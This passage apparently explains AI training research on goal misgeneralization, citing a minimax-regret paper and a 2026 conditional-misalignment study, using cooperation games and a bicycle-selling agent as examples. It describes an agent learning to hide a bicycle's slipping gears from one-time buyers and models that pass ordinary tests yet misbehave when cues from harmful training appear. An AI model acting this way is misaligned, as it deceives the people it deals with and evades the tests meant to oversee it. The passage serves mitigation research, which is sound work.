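Including a few one-shot games in training may not be enough to prevent carry-over. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) give the example of a mouse that learns to run to a corner because the cheese is usually there. They prove that when exceptions are rare enough, an agent pursuing the wrong goal can still score almost as well as possible. Likewise, a model that always cooperates can score almost as well as possible if one-shot games are rare in its training.

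One solution is to choose training situations by regret, the gap between the model's score and the best possible score. A model that always cooperates has no regret against tit-for-tat but a regret of 1 point in each one-shot game, so this method would keep presenting one-shot games until the model stopped cooperating in them. In maze experiments, such methods prevented models from learning the wrong goal more often than random selection, though not every time.

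The method depends on rewarding the right behaviour in the exceptional cases. If the reward is only the model's own points, mixed training teaches it to exploit strangers. An agent selling a bicycle might learn to hide its slipping gears from every buyer it doesn't expect to meet again, which many owners would not want. Developers could instead reward the agent for being honest about the bicycle and cautious about claims the buyer can't support. They should also check that the model still cooperates in long relationships.

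Mixed training may also hide a habit without removing it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that models trained on a mixture of harmful and harmless data could behave well in ordinary tests but misbehave when a prompt contained cues from the harmful training. In the same way, a model might become cautious when a prompt announces a single round but stay too trusting in a one-time sale described in the style of its long games. Tests after mixed training should therefore include cues from those games.

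Other parties could also learn to exploit the cues. If a model trusts people it expects to meet again, a dishonest buyer could gain its trust just by promising to come back next month. The training mixture should include partners who make that promise and never return, so that the model learns to look for better evidence of a future relationship, such as a signed contract for later purchases.
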